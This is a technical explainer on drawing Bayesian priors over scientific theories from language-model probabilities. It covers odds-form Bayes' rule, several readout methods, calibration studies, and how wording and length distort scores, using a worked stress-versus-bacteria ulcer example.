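# Language-model probabilities as priors over scientific theories

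## What a prior over theories is and how a language model can supply one

A prior over scientific theories is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to competing theories before taking some body of data into account. A theory, or hypothesis, is any statement about how the world works that can be true or false, from general relativity to a claim about one drug. The idea of a prior comes from Bayesian inference, the part of probability theory that deals with how evidence should change degrees of belief. For most of its history, the people doing the inference had to come up with the prior themselves. In the last few years, some researchers have instead taken it from a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. They write each theory as an ordinary sentence, get a number for that sentence from the model, and use it as the theory's starting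 probability.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose two theories, A and B, compete to explain the same data. The likelihood of the data under A is the probability that the data would come out as they did if A were true, and the same goes for B. Dividing the likelihood under B by the likelihood under A gives the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the data are if B is true than if A is. Bayes' rule for the pair is then

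posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, written out with a bar for "given",

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = P(B) / P(A) × P(data | B) / P(data | A)

where the left-hand side, the posterior odds, compares the two theories after the data have come in. The more familiar version of the rule gives the probability of a single theory and has P(data) in the denominator. That term is a nuisance, because working it out requires every rival theory to be on the table, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. In the odds form it cancels. What remains is a clean division of labour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* spells out: the evidence acts on the comparison only through the likelihood ratio, and everything else a reasoner knows has to come in through the prior odds.

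Suppose theory A is that stress and acid cause stomach ulcers, and theory B is that a bacterium causes them. Doctors long held something like A, and B turned out to be right about most ulcers, but the numbers in this example are invented. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against B, and researchers run a series of studies whose results are each four times as probable under B as under A, then each study multiplies the odds in favor of B by 4.

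| Studies so far | Odds | Bits still needed to bring B level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 against B | 10 |
| 1 | 250 to 1 against B | 8 |
| 2 | about 62 to 1 against B | 6 |
| 3 | about 16 to 1 against B | 4 |
| 4 | about 4 to 1 against B | 2 |
| 5 | about even | 0 |

Five studies multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, which almost exactly cancels the 1,000 to 1 odds against B. A sixth would put B ahead by about 4 to 1, giving it a probability of about 80%.

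The last column gives the same calculation in bits. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, so a 4 to 1 study is worth two bits, and odds of 1,000 to 1 are just under ten. Multiplying odds corresponds to adding bits, so the column shows how much evidence it takes to overcome a low prior. Theory B starts almost ten bits behind, and each study reduces the gap by two.

The multiplication is legitimate only if the studies are independent, meaning that once you suppose A true (or B true), the result of one study has no bearing on the result of the next. Five papers on the same forty patients do not count as five independent studies. The prior can also easily dominate the result. Had the odds against B started at a million to one, the same five studies would have left them at about a thousand to one. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the prior tends to matter less as evidence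 accumulates, so long as the true theory's prior is not too close to zero. But a field with only two good studies on a question has not accumulated much evidence, so its conclusion still depends mostly on the prior.

### Why theories have no natural prior

Some priors come from counting. The same entry describes a blood test for HIV that comes back positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected ones, a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1. If one in ten people in the patient's group carries the virus, a positive result raises the probability of infection to 69%. If one in a thousand does, the probability rises only to 2%. A doctor can get these priors by counting infected people, but we can't find a prior for the theory that bacteria cause ulcers this way, because we have no population of worlds in which to count how often it is true.

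Data alone cannot decide between theories, because anyone can build a theory to fit the data. For example, one could claim that stress and acid cause all ulcers except those of the patients in the five studies, and that a passing comet made those cases come out exactly as recorded. This theory gives the five results a likelihood of 1, a higher likelihood than B gives them. Its only fault is that it is absurd, and Bayes' rule can account for that only through the prior.

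Ordinary language can express infinitely many theories of ulcers. A prior can't give them all the same probability, because any positive probability, however small, would add up to more than 1 across all of them. Something therefore has to determine which theories start out more probable than others.

Even for a short list of theories, "treat them all alike" doesn't settle their probabilities until someone decides how to count them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. If we divide the range of lengths into three equal intervals and treat them alike, the probability that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If we instead divide the range of areas, 1 to 16 square centimetres, into fifteen equal intervals, three of them cover the same squares, so the probability is 3/15, or 1/5. The same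 problem arises with theories. If A and B are the whole list, each gets 1/2. Splitting B into ten theories, one for each of ten suspect bacteria, while leaving A alone raises the probability of the bacterial explanation to 10/11 without any new evidence from patients.

Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and they have not solved it. Rudolf Carnap tried to read priors off the grammatical form of sentences, giving equal weight to sentences that differ only in the names they contain. He could do this only for extremely simple formal languages, and most logicians now think the whole project failed, because what a theory means should affect how plausible it is. The description-length prior, a related idea still in use, halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. It can handle the endless list of theories because the shares shrink as theories get longer.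 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) build on this prior in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they propose "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without acting in it. They acknowledge that the choice of language for writing the theories down is unsettled. This choice can greatly change a theory's prior, since theory B is short in a language with a word for "bacterium" but needs a paragraph of biology in a language without one.

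Subjective Bayesians instead allow any internally consistent prior. They argue that people with different background knowledge can reasonably start with different priors, and that shared evidence will eventually bring their beliefs together, though critics point out that this may take a long time. This is a tolerable answer for a scientist who has studied ulcers for twenty years, but it doesn't help someone building a machine, who needs a probability for each sentence the machine generates.

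### How a language model gives a sentence a probability

A language model does have such a number. In the plain words of Calvin University's *376 Unit 1*, a set of course notes, it assigns a probability to every possible document. It does this piece by piece. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any stretch of text it gives a probability to each token that might come next. The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps, and *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) sets the formula out in full:

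P(string) = P(first token) × P(second token | first) × … × P(end | all the tokens)

The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. Without it, the product would be the probability that a text *begins* with those words, which is larger.

To use more invented figures, suppose a model gives "Stress" a probability of 1/512 as an opening word, then 1/16 to "causes", 1/64 to "ulcers" and 1/4 to stopping. The text probability of the sentence is the product, about 1 in 2 million. Suppose the steps for "Bacteria cause ulcers" are 1/1,024, 1/16, 1/1,024 and 1/4, which comes to about 1 in 67 million. The first sentence is 32 times more probable as text. A builder who used that ratio directly as prior odds would start theory B five bits behind, and three of the studies above would put it ahead. This is the crudest readout, or method of getting a number for a hypothesis out of a model.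 The probability also belongs to one wording, and a theory can have many. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) mentions the worry that a model will express some hypotheses in many forms and so give them more than their share of probability. The model therefore has a built-in way of counting, but this does not solve the counting problem.

The token probabilities all come from one training objective. Developers run the model over a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and at each position they adjust it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

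### Why builders want to use it

One advantage of using a language model as a prior is that it covers a wider range of hypotheses. Someone who builds a conventional Bayesian model first picks a family of hypotheses, such as straight lines, and can then learn only which line fits best. A language model can score or produce any sentence. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) uses this to run Bayesian inference directly over rules written in English, so one hypothesis can describe a straight line while its rival is a rule about whether a number's digits add up to an even total. The prior is the model's own distribution over text.

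The other attraction of language models is the knowledge in their training text, which includes textbooks, papers and a great deal of argument about both. Some of what experts find plausible ends up in the probabilities. Ellis (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. He modelled an experiment in which people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judge which other numbers belong with them. A language model proposed up to a hundred candidate rules in English, such as "powers of two", and Ellis weighted each rule by how well it fitted the examples and by its text probability under a small open model. The results matched the average judgment of eight human participants fairly well, and very closely when he instead tuned the prior to human judgments. Raw text probability therefore carried information about which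 rules people find natural, but it was clearly not the best available prior even for predicting those judgments.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) addresses a more practical problem, which is that some people understand their data but cannot write a statistical model. The user describes the situation in plain words, and a language model writes many candidate statistical models as code. Each candidate's posterior weight is proportional to the probability that the language model would write it, given the description, times the probability of the observed data under that candidate. In one test, a coin came up heads 14 times out of 20, and Domke described it as fresh from the US mint, as apparently a standard penny but not closely examined, or as visibly bent. Although the data were the same each time, the final estimates of the coin's bias differed, roughly as a sensible person would expect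 from the descriptions. The method is appealing because users can supply, in a sentence, background knowledge that they could not have put into a formula.

Domke also warns that his method, which draws candidates from the language model at random, needs far more draws when the model gives very little probability to the candidates that fit the data best. In the ulcer example, if theory B turns up about once in a thousand draws, a run of a thousand draws will miss it more than a third of the time. A theory that never turns up has in effect a prior of zero, so no number of studies can raise its probability.

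Discovery systems now use such priors on real data. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that invents hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by writing and running code, and looks for results that shift the language model's own belief, which it measures before and after the test. They ran it on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. When they showed the findings to domain experts, the experts were also surprised by about two-thirds of the ones that had surprised the model. That is decent evidence that the model's prior resembles an expert's expectations. (It does not tell us how often the experts' expectations were right.)

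Other methods use a language model to propose theories but not to weight them. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest equations that might describe an experiment, because of its broad scientific knowledge, and then gives every equation in the pool the same prior weight. The language model is only a proposal distribution, the source of the candidates. The data determine which candidate is chosen, although an equation that the model never suggests cannot be chosen.

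The main difficulty is that the model learned to predict what people write, whereas a prior should measure how likely a claim is to be true. A model trained only on medical text from the decades when doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid would correctly give "stress causes ulcers" a high text probability, because doctors often wrote that. A larger model, or more text from the same decades, would only improve the predictions of what those doctors wrote. The two probabilities are still related, since people often write things because they have evidence for them, which is presumably why the experiments above work as well as they do. Ellis's test also favored the model, because he wanted to match human judgment. But nothing in next-token training separates claims that people repeat because they are true from claims that they repeat for other reasons. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026)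 base their design on this distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system would record most ordinary sources as communication acts, of the form "someone claimed x", and work out separately whether x is true.

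## How a model's output becomes a weight on a hypothesis

To get a weight for a hypothesis from a language model, a researcher can use the probability the model assigns to the text of a sentence stating it, ask the model whether the sentence is true, ask it for a probability, or run it a few hundred times and count the answers. These methods can give very different results for the same hypothesis, so "the model's prior" is ambiguous until someone chooses a method.

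### The text probability of the sentence

This readout multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, as in the ulcer example. According to *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how models judge conditional statements, the result is well defined and reproducible for a fixed model, and anyone can see how much each token contributed. Its main fault is that longer sentences tend to score lower whatever they claim, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1.

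Suppose someone states theory B more carefully, as "Bacteria cause most ulcers of the stomach". If the four added words have probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the careful version loses ten bits, which is as much as all five studies in the ulcer example supplied. Averaging over the number of tokens takes away the penalty, but the average is no longer the probability of anything, and Bayes' rule needs a probability. (The score also shifts between wordings of the same length.)

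A sentence's probability can also be impossible to get in practice. Domke points out that some commercial providers don't disclose token probabilities. And if a model writes out its thinking before answering, the probability of its final sentence is a sum over every line of thinking that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up.

### The probability of "true"

Alternatively, a builder can put the hypothesis in the prompt, ask whether it is true, and look at the probabilities of the possible answer words:

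P(hypothesis) ≈ P("true" | prompt) / [P("true" | prompt) + P("false" | prompt)]

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.10, the hypothesis gets a weight of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The formula ignores the other 0.60, which went to openings like "It" or "Partly". The length of the hypothesis matters much less here, because the hypothesis is in the prompt and the model only has to predict one word.

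A one-word answer also leaves the model no room to work anything out. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used a yes/no version of this readout in the game of Twenty Questions. The model listed animals and judged whether each one fit the answers so far, and the researchers rescaled the results to add up to 1. When the models couldn't reason first, their probabilities soon drifted far from what Bayes' rule implied, and the weakest models almost never found the animal.

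The rescaling step is itself risky when the candidates are theories, because it assumes that the right answer is on the list and that only one answer can be right. The second assumption holds when the candidates are guesses about a hidden animal, but it can fail for theories about the cause of ulcers, since bacteria can cause some ulcers while something else causes others.

### A number the model states

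The easiest way to get a weight from a model is to ask it for a probability between 0 and 1. This works with any chat model, and the model can reason before it answers.

There is decent evidence that the stated number reflects something stable, at least in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains. One domain was forecasting social-science experiments, where the model judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average. Each case had 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at given odds. They then fitted a single hidden number per case and tested whether the number inferred from some answers could predict the rest. In highly capable models, it put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the order implied by the remaining answers, and a directly stated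 probability was a fairly good measure of it. Weaker models did much worse. The test provides little evidence about whether the hidden number is accurate, since a model could be consistently wrong.

Consistency also suffers when the questions come in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related future events and looked for sets of answers that a bettor could exploit for a guaranteed profit, which is possible exactly when the answers break the rules of probability. (If a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, someone can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.1 and pay out 1.) With a fresh chat for each question, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. With all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, had a violation in one scenario out of 30.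 A system that scores each theory in a separate call may therefore collect numbers that don't fit any single prior. The numbers may still reflect what drives the model's choices, since, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes, a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

Many hypotheses concern a quantity, such as the share of ulcer patients who carry a bacterium. A prior for such a hypothesis needs a spread as well as a best guess, and the spreads that models state are unreliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, and requested a 95% interval with each estimate. They computed the correct answers from raw data so that the models couldn't simply recall published figures. The intervals should have contained the correct answer 95%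 of the time, but they did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 43%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 was under 10%.

If the models' errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval that covers the true value only 44% of the time is about 3.4 times too narrow, and one that covers it 9% of the time is about 17 times too narrow. The standard formula for combining a bell-shaped prior with data weights the prior by one over the square of its spread. Taking the intervals at face value would therefore give the model's guess about 11 times the weight it should have for the best intervals, and about 300 times for the worst.

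Hobor and colleagues ran the reasoning models at low, medium and high effort and found no significant change in coverage overall. Web search made the estimates worse on average. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier test on rough-estimation questions, found that 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they sampled from a distribution with its tails cut off. In a prior over theories, the unpopular candidates are in the tails, so they would get too little probability. Both teams could restore coverage by widening the intervals based on errors on questions with known answers.

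### The share of repeated samples

A builder can also ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. The question can ask for a hypothesis, in which case each hypothesis is weighted by the share of runs in which the model names it. Or it can ask whether a particular hypothesis is true, and the weight is the share of runs in which the model says yes. Both methods assume that the spread of the answers roughly matches the uncertainty a reasonable person would have.

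A model's repeated answers to the same question often vary far less than the options it lists in a single response. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tried both methods on travel destinations with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Three hundred requests to name one destination produced two different places, while a single request for a list with probabilities produced 35. If these had been theories, counting repeated answers would have given nearly all of them a prior of zero.

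Asking for the whole list is a sensible repair, but the probabilities on it may measure the wrong thing. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the developers of one such method, Verbalized Sampling, checked its probabilities by comparing them with how often each answer occurs in a body of text. A list that passes this check could still be a poor guide to which answers are true.

Drawing more samples also doesn't add knowledge. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models for priors on regression coefficients, which measure how much an outcome such as a house price changes with each feature of the house. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, across rewordings of the prompt, and even between Anthropic's and Google's models. The average of 20 draws was no more accurate than one draw. If a program treats such draws as independent opinions,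 its stated uncertainty shrinks with each one while the shared error remains.

Much of that shared error arose because the models tended to give the effect of a feature alone, while a regression coefficient gives its effect with the other features held fixed. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels like "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same neutral default every time, so whatever the prior contributed came from the names. On 18 further problems, the model's best guesses improved predictions on six and worsened them on four.

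### Iterated in-context learning

People can't report their priors very accurately either, so psychologists infer them with a method called iterated learning. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it to GPT-4. To find the model's prior over how long men live, they told it that a man was 20 and asked what age he would reach. Suppose the model answers 65. The program picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and asks about a man of 51. The model now answers 78, so the program picks an age between 1 and 78, and so on. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each and took the final answers as a sample from the prior.

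The method works if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, P(h | d), where h is the hypothesis and d the data in the prompt. Suppose that at some point the answers are already distributed according to the prior, P(h). After one more round, the probability of a new answer h′ is

Σ_d [Σ_h P(h) P(d | h)] P(h′ | d) = Σ_d P(d) P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

so the answers are still distributed according to the prior. Under mild conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else ends up there too. No one has to ask the model for a probability at any stage.

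GPT-4's priors for lifespans, film running times and cake baking times peaked in the same places as those of human participants. GPT-4 was more accurate than people about the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate. In Zhu and Griffiths's tests on new questions about cause and effect, the recovered priors predicted GPT-4's answers only slightly better than a flat prior did. The correlation with its answers was 0.86 for the recovered priors and 0.85 for the flat prior when the cause produced the effect, and 0.79 and 0.72 when the cause prevented it.

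The assumption about random draws can fail. In one task, the model sees the results of ten coin flips and predicts how many heads would come up in a hundred. GPT-4's chains ended mostly near 0 or 100, as if it expected nearly all coins to be completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose a model merely copies the proportion, answering 70 when it sees 7 heads in 10. The program then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and gets perhaps 8, so the model answers 80. The count keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Because the expected count is the same from one round to the next, a chain that starts at 7 heads ends at 10 heads 70% of the time. The final distribution would look like a strong belief in biased coins, although this model has no prior.

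Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different values, because a real prior should come out the same whatever the starting value. On coins, GPT-4o mini failed this test almost exactly as the copying model would. Two Claude models and Llama 3.1 passed, and the Claude models' priors centred on a fair coin. On lifespans, every model passed. These models all date from 2024, but the test takes little compute and can be run on any model.

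This loop is harder to apply to theories than to lifespans, because every round needs new data simulated from the model's last answer. Simulating data for a lifespan only requires picking a random age, but for "bacteria cause ulcers", someone first has to write down what a study would find if the theory were true.

### Proposing hypotheses and weighing them

Domke's Large Language Bayes uses the counting readout without writing down a prior. A candidate's weight depends on how likely the language model is to write it and on how well it predicts the data. Sampling accounts for the first factor, because likelier candidates turn up more often. Domke therefore draws about a thousand candidates and weights each draw by its fit to the data alone, so a candidate drawn ten times is counted ten times.

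In one of his tests, a user has recorded 22 days of weather, eight of them rainy, including the last three, and wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. Of 1,024 candidates, 960 ran. Many treated the days as unrelated and put the chance of rain near 36%. Others modeled each day as usually resembling the one before and put it at about 67%. The plain average of all the candidates was 57%. Weighting them by fit raised this to 79%, almost entirely because of one candidate that allowed for dependence over several days, and the prior contributed mainly by producing that candidate.

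Domke discards candidates whose code doesn't run, which changes the prior. On a harder problem about the gold content of a rod, only 71 of 16,384 candidates survived with the larger dataset. The resulting prior covers only statistical models that the language model can write without a mistake, and how easy a statistical model is to write has no obvious connection with whether it is true.

The language model is doing two jobs here. It proposes the candidates, and the frequency of its proposals also serves as the prior that weighs them. A builder can separate the two jobs with importance weights, a standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. If q(h) is the probability that the model proposes hypothesis h, and P(h) is the prior the builder actually wants, then each draw gets the weight

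P(h) × P(data | h) / q(h)

Dividing by q(h) cancels the effect of proposing some hypotheses too often. Suppose the builder wants prior odds of 4 to 1 for theory A (stress and acid), and the studies so far favor theory B (bacteria) by 16 to 1. The correct posterior odds are then 4 to 1 for B, a probability of 80%. But the language model was trained mostly on old textbooks, and 99% of its proposals are theory A.

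| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Draws out of 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Prior wanted, P(h) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Proposal probability, q(h) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood relative to A | 1 | 16 |
| Weight of each draw | 0.81 | 320 |
| Total weight | 800 | 3,200 |

The totals are 4 to 1 for B, which is correct even though the proposals were lopsided. If the builder had weighted the same draws by likelihood alone, the totals would have been 990 and 160, giving B 14%. That would be right for someone whose prior odds were 99 to 1 against B.

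The corrected result depends on about ten draws, and if chance had produced only five, B would have come out at 67%. Reweighting also cannot recover a theory that never appears among the draws. The formula requires q(h), a text probability that is often unavailable for the reasons Domke gives. Without it, a builder can remove duplicate candidates and give each remaining one its prior weight once, as Yuh and colleagues do with their pool of equations. Then it no longer matters how often the model proposed a theory, as long as it did so at least once.

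A system can also end up with its proposals as its prior by accident. In Levy, Colas and colleagues' *WorldLLM* (2025), one language model proposes rules for a small text game about growing plants and animals, and another scores how well the rules predict what happens. The system keeps a new set of rules if it predicts better, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the likelihood ratio. Levy and colleagues assume a uniform prior, which favors no set of rules. But this acceptance test is only valid if the proposer is as likely to move from the old rules to the new ones as back again, and a language model's proposals don't have this symmetry. If its proposals didn't depend on the current rules, the system would end up sampling rules in proportion to their proposal probability times their likelihood, so the proposal probabilities would act as the prior. To correct this, the test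 needs a factor for the relative probability of the two moves. Leaving it out is probably harmless in a system that only has to predict a game better, but it would matter if someone read the results as probabilities of theories.

### Surprise as a reward in AutoDiscovery

AutoDiscovery, the system by Agarwal and colleagues that looks for results that shift a model's belief, uses the second kind of counting, where the hypothesis is fixed. The original version prompts GPT-4o 30 times to label a hypothesis true or false. If k of the answers are "true", the prior is a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + k and 31 − k and mean (1 + k)/32. The system then runs an experiment, collects 30 more answers with the results in the prompt, and adds those counts to the old ones to get the posterior.

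The surprise is the distance between the two curves. The system rewarded it only when the average crossed 0.5, flipping the verdict, and used the rewards to decide which line of hypotheses to explore next. Measuring belief before and after worked much better than asking the model outright whether a finding was surprising. About two-thirds of the findings it produced also surprised the human judges, compared with 11% when the model was asked outright.

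In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues replaced the true/false answers with a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They had found that a forced choice exaggerates moderate beliefs, since a model that leans towards a hypothesis can answer "true" nearly every time. They also added a "cannot comment" option, which lets the system distinguish balanced evidence from ignorance. Thirty answers of "uncertain" give a curve bunched around 0.5, whereas thirty of "cannot comment" leave it flat.

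The same update reports a test of whether the explicit arithmetic is necessary. GPT-4o's prior for the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" averaged 0.96. When the researchers put 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements in the prompt, the model's own updated belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. The explicit arithmetic gave 0.74.

The test does show GPT-4o discarding its prior, but 0.74 is hard to defend. It is roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51, because the formula gives equal weight to the answers collected before and after the evidence. Twice as many answers afterwards would have given about 0.67, with no change in the evidence. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, exactly balanced evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the prior at 0.96. AutoDiscovery's quantity is closer to a rate of support than to a plain truth value, and on that reading some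 fall is reasonable. But the size of the fall should then depend on how much the 50 statements are worth relative to everything known before, not on how many times someone queried the model. Agarwal and colleagues have since added a setting that lets the user choose the weight of the evidence.

### Whether models apply Bayes' rule unaided

Systems need this external arithmetic because models don't update correctly on evidence in the prompt. A Bayesian can't expect new evidence to move a belief in a particular direction. If a doctor expects tomorrow's test to raise the probability of an ulcer whichever way it comes out, the doctor should raise it today. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models violated this condition in 2024 experiments with simulated coin flips and bell-curve data. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the posteriors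 two models reported were consistently lower than those implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods.

Reasoning makes models' posteriors much more accurate, at least when the problem is fully specified. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models the prior and all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors were far off, and their success at identifying the protein ended at least 30% below that of a perfect Bayesian. With reasoning, recent open models such as Gemma 4 came close to the exact answer regardless of the number of experiments.

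In a harder version with no exact formula, models couldn't find the correct posterior by reasoning alone, and they produced results for simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro had a tool for running code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the correct posterior.

A prompt about scientific theories doesn't give their likelihoods, so the Twenty Questions result is more relevant. In that test the model has to supply the likelihoods itself, and the researchers check only whether its posterior agrees with them. Reasoning helped every model, and the best stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues conclude that builders can drop much of the machinery that now updates the probabilities for the model. They would still explicitly record the current probabilities outside the model, because separate conversations with the same model don't agree.

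## How wording changes the score of a hypothesis

Every readout starts from a sentence, but many sentences can express the same hypothesis. "Bacteria cause ulcers", "Ulcers come from bacteria" and "Bacterial infection is the cause of ulcers" express the same proposition, meaning that they are true in exactly the same circumstances. A prior should therefore give all three the same probability, but a language model gives each wording its own text probability, so the theory's probability is spread over all its possible wordings.

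Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, split text probability into its ingredients. If we set aside grammatical mistakes and sentences with several meanings, their idea comes down to

P(sentence) = P(message) × P(wording | message)

Hu and colleagues study grammar, so the effect of a sentence's message on its probability gets in their way. GPT-2, an early model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Someone building a prior over theories has the opposite problem, because they want to score the message but the probability also depends on the wording.

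### Surface-form competition

The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so probability given to one wording of an idea leaves less for the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

The same thing can happen to theories. Suppose a model completes the sentence "Most stomach ulcers come from" with these invented probabilities:

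| Completion | Theory | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| bacteria | B | 0.16 |
| a bacterial infection | B | 0.14 |
| bacterial infection | B | 0.12 |
| a bacterium | B | 0.10 |
| infection with bacteria | B | 0.08 |
| stress | A | 0.24 |
| psychological stress | A | 0.06 |
| anything else | neither | 0.10 |

The wordings of theory B have a total probability of 0.60 and those of theory A have 0.30, so the model gives the bacterial theory twice the probability of the stress theory. But a builder who scores only "a bacterial infection" against "stress" gets 0.14 against 0.24 and concludes that stress is more likely. "Stress" scores higher than any single wording of theory B because people have more common ways of stating the bacterial theory, and its probability is split among them.

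Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition can change the winner only if the probability outside the listed options is at least as large as the gap between the top two. Here 0.62 falls outside and the gap is 0.10, so competition could change the winner. When they showed the options in the prompt, along with two worked examples, competition could have changed an instruction-tuned model's answer in at most 5% of cases. It is therefore mainly a problem for builders who score free-standing sentences.

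### The price of extra words

The length penalty on text probability can be much larger than the ten bits in the previous section's example. Suppose someone extends "Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" with "in people who do not regularly take painkillers". If the extension adds eight tokens at 2 bits each, the probability falls by 16 bits, a factor of 65,536. Offsetting that would take eight studies that each favor the theory by 4 to 1.

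The careful sentence is more likely to be true, but its prior is 65,536 times lower. Some painkillers also cause ulcers, so leaving out the people who take them makes it more likely that bacteria cause most of the remaining cases. Some longer hypotheses do deserve a lower prior because they add a claim that might be false, but a penalty based on token count also lowers the prior of hypotheses whose extra words only add a caution.

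Dividing by length is the usual remedy:

score = (1/n) × log P(sentence), where n is the number of tokens

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length often works because tokens are roughly equally frequent, so the length of a string is a crude estimate of how improbable it would be in any context. But the division can overcorrect. Suppose the short sentence about ulcers has 6 tokens and a negative log probability of 24 bits, or 4 bits per token. The extended version has 14 tokens and 40 bits, or about 2.9 per token, so the longer sentence now scores better. *LBR* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, attributes this to the assumption that all tokens are equally informative. Tokens that are almost certain given the ones before them, such as the later pieces of a long Latin name, increase the length but add almost no bits, so they lower the average.

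Researchers haven't agreed on a standard correction. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw scores for one benchmark, scores divided by the number of characters for five others, and pointwise mutual information for three more.

### Comparing a sentence with itself

Pointwise mutual information compares a sentence's probability in an informative context with its probability in a neutral one:

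score = log [ P(sentence | context) / P(sentence | neutral context) ]

A rare word or a long phrase lowers a sentence's probability both with and without the context, so most of its effect cancels in the ratio of the two. In the earlier example, "Stress causes ulcers" had a surprisal of 21 bits as free-standing text and "Bacteria cause ulcers" had a surprisal of 26. Suppose that after "A medical journal reports that", the surprisals are 20 and 19 bits. The context has raised the log probability of the first sentence by 1 bit and that of the second by 7, so theory B scores 6 bits higher.

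Holtzman and colleagues found that a version of this score was best, or tied for best, on 62% to 87% of their multiple-choice datasets, depending on the size of the model. With the largest GPT-3, it reached 58% accuracy on a set of school science questions, compared with 33% for raw probability. It did much worse than length averaging on a test of choosing how a passage continues, 54% against 77%. They also reversed the questions in one dataset, so that the model scored the same string after each candidate answer and wordings could not compete. They took the results as evidence that competition was the main cause of the raw method's errors. However, reversing the questions improved the accuracy of raw scoring for only four of the eight models, so the accuracy figures are less clear.

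The method has a more basic fault as a way to get a prior. By Bayes' rule, the ratio above equals P(context | sentence) / P(context), which measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the context and is therefore a kind of likelihood. The division removes the effect of wording, but it also removes the hypothesis's own starting probability, which is what the builder wanted. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out a related effect, that an answer that is "popular" under the model because it fits many questions gets an artificially low score.

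A newer variant keeps the sentence fixed and changes only whether the prompt presents it as factual. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, calculate

log-odds that a claim is true = log P(claim | "factual") − log P(claim | "non-factual") + prior log-odds

They tested it on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, with open models of up to 14 billion parameters. A random score ranks a true claim above a false one 50% of the time. Either text probability alone did so 60% to 63% of the time, and the contrast between them 69%. Dividing by length made almost no difference, as expected when both terms contain the same sentence. Asking the model for a true-or-false verdict and rescaling the probabilities of the two answers, as in the formula in the previous section, also reached 69%, while the unscaled probability of "true" reached only 59%. These results are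 modest for simple facts, and disputed theories are presumably harder.

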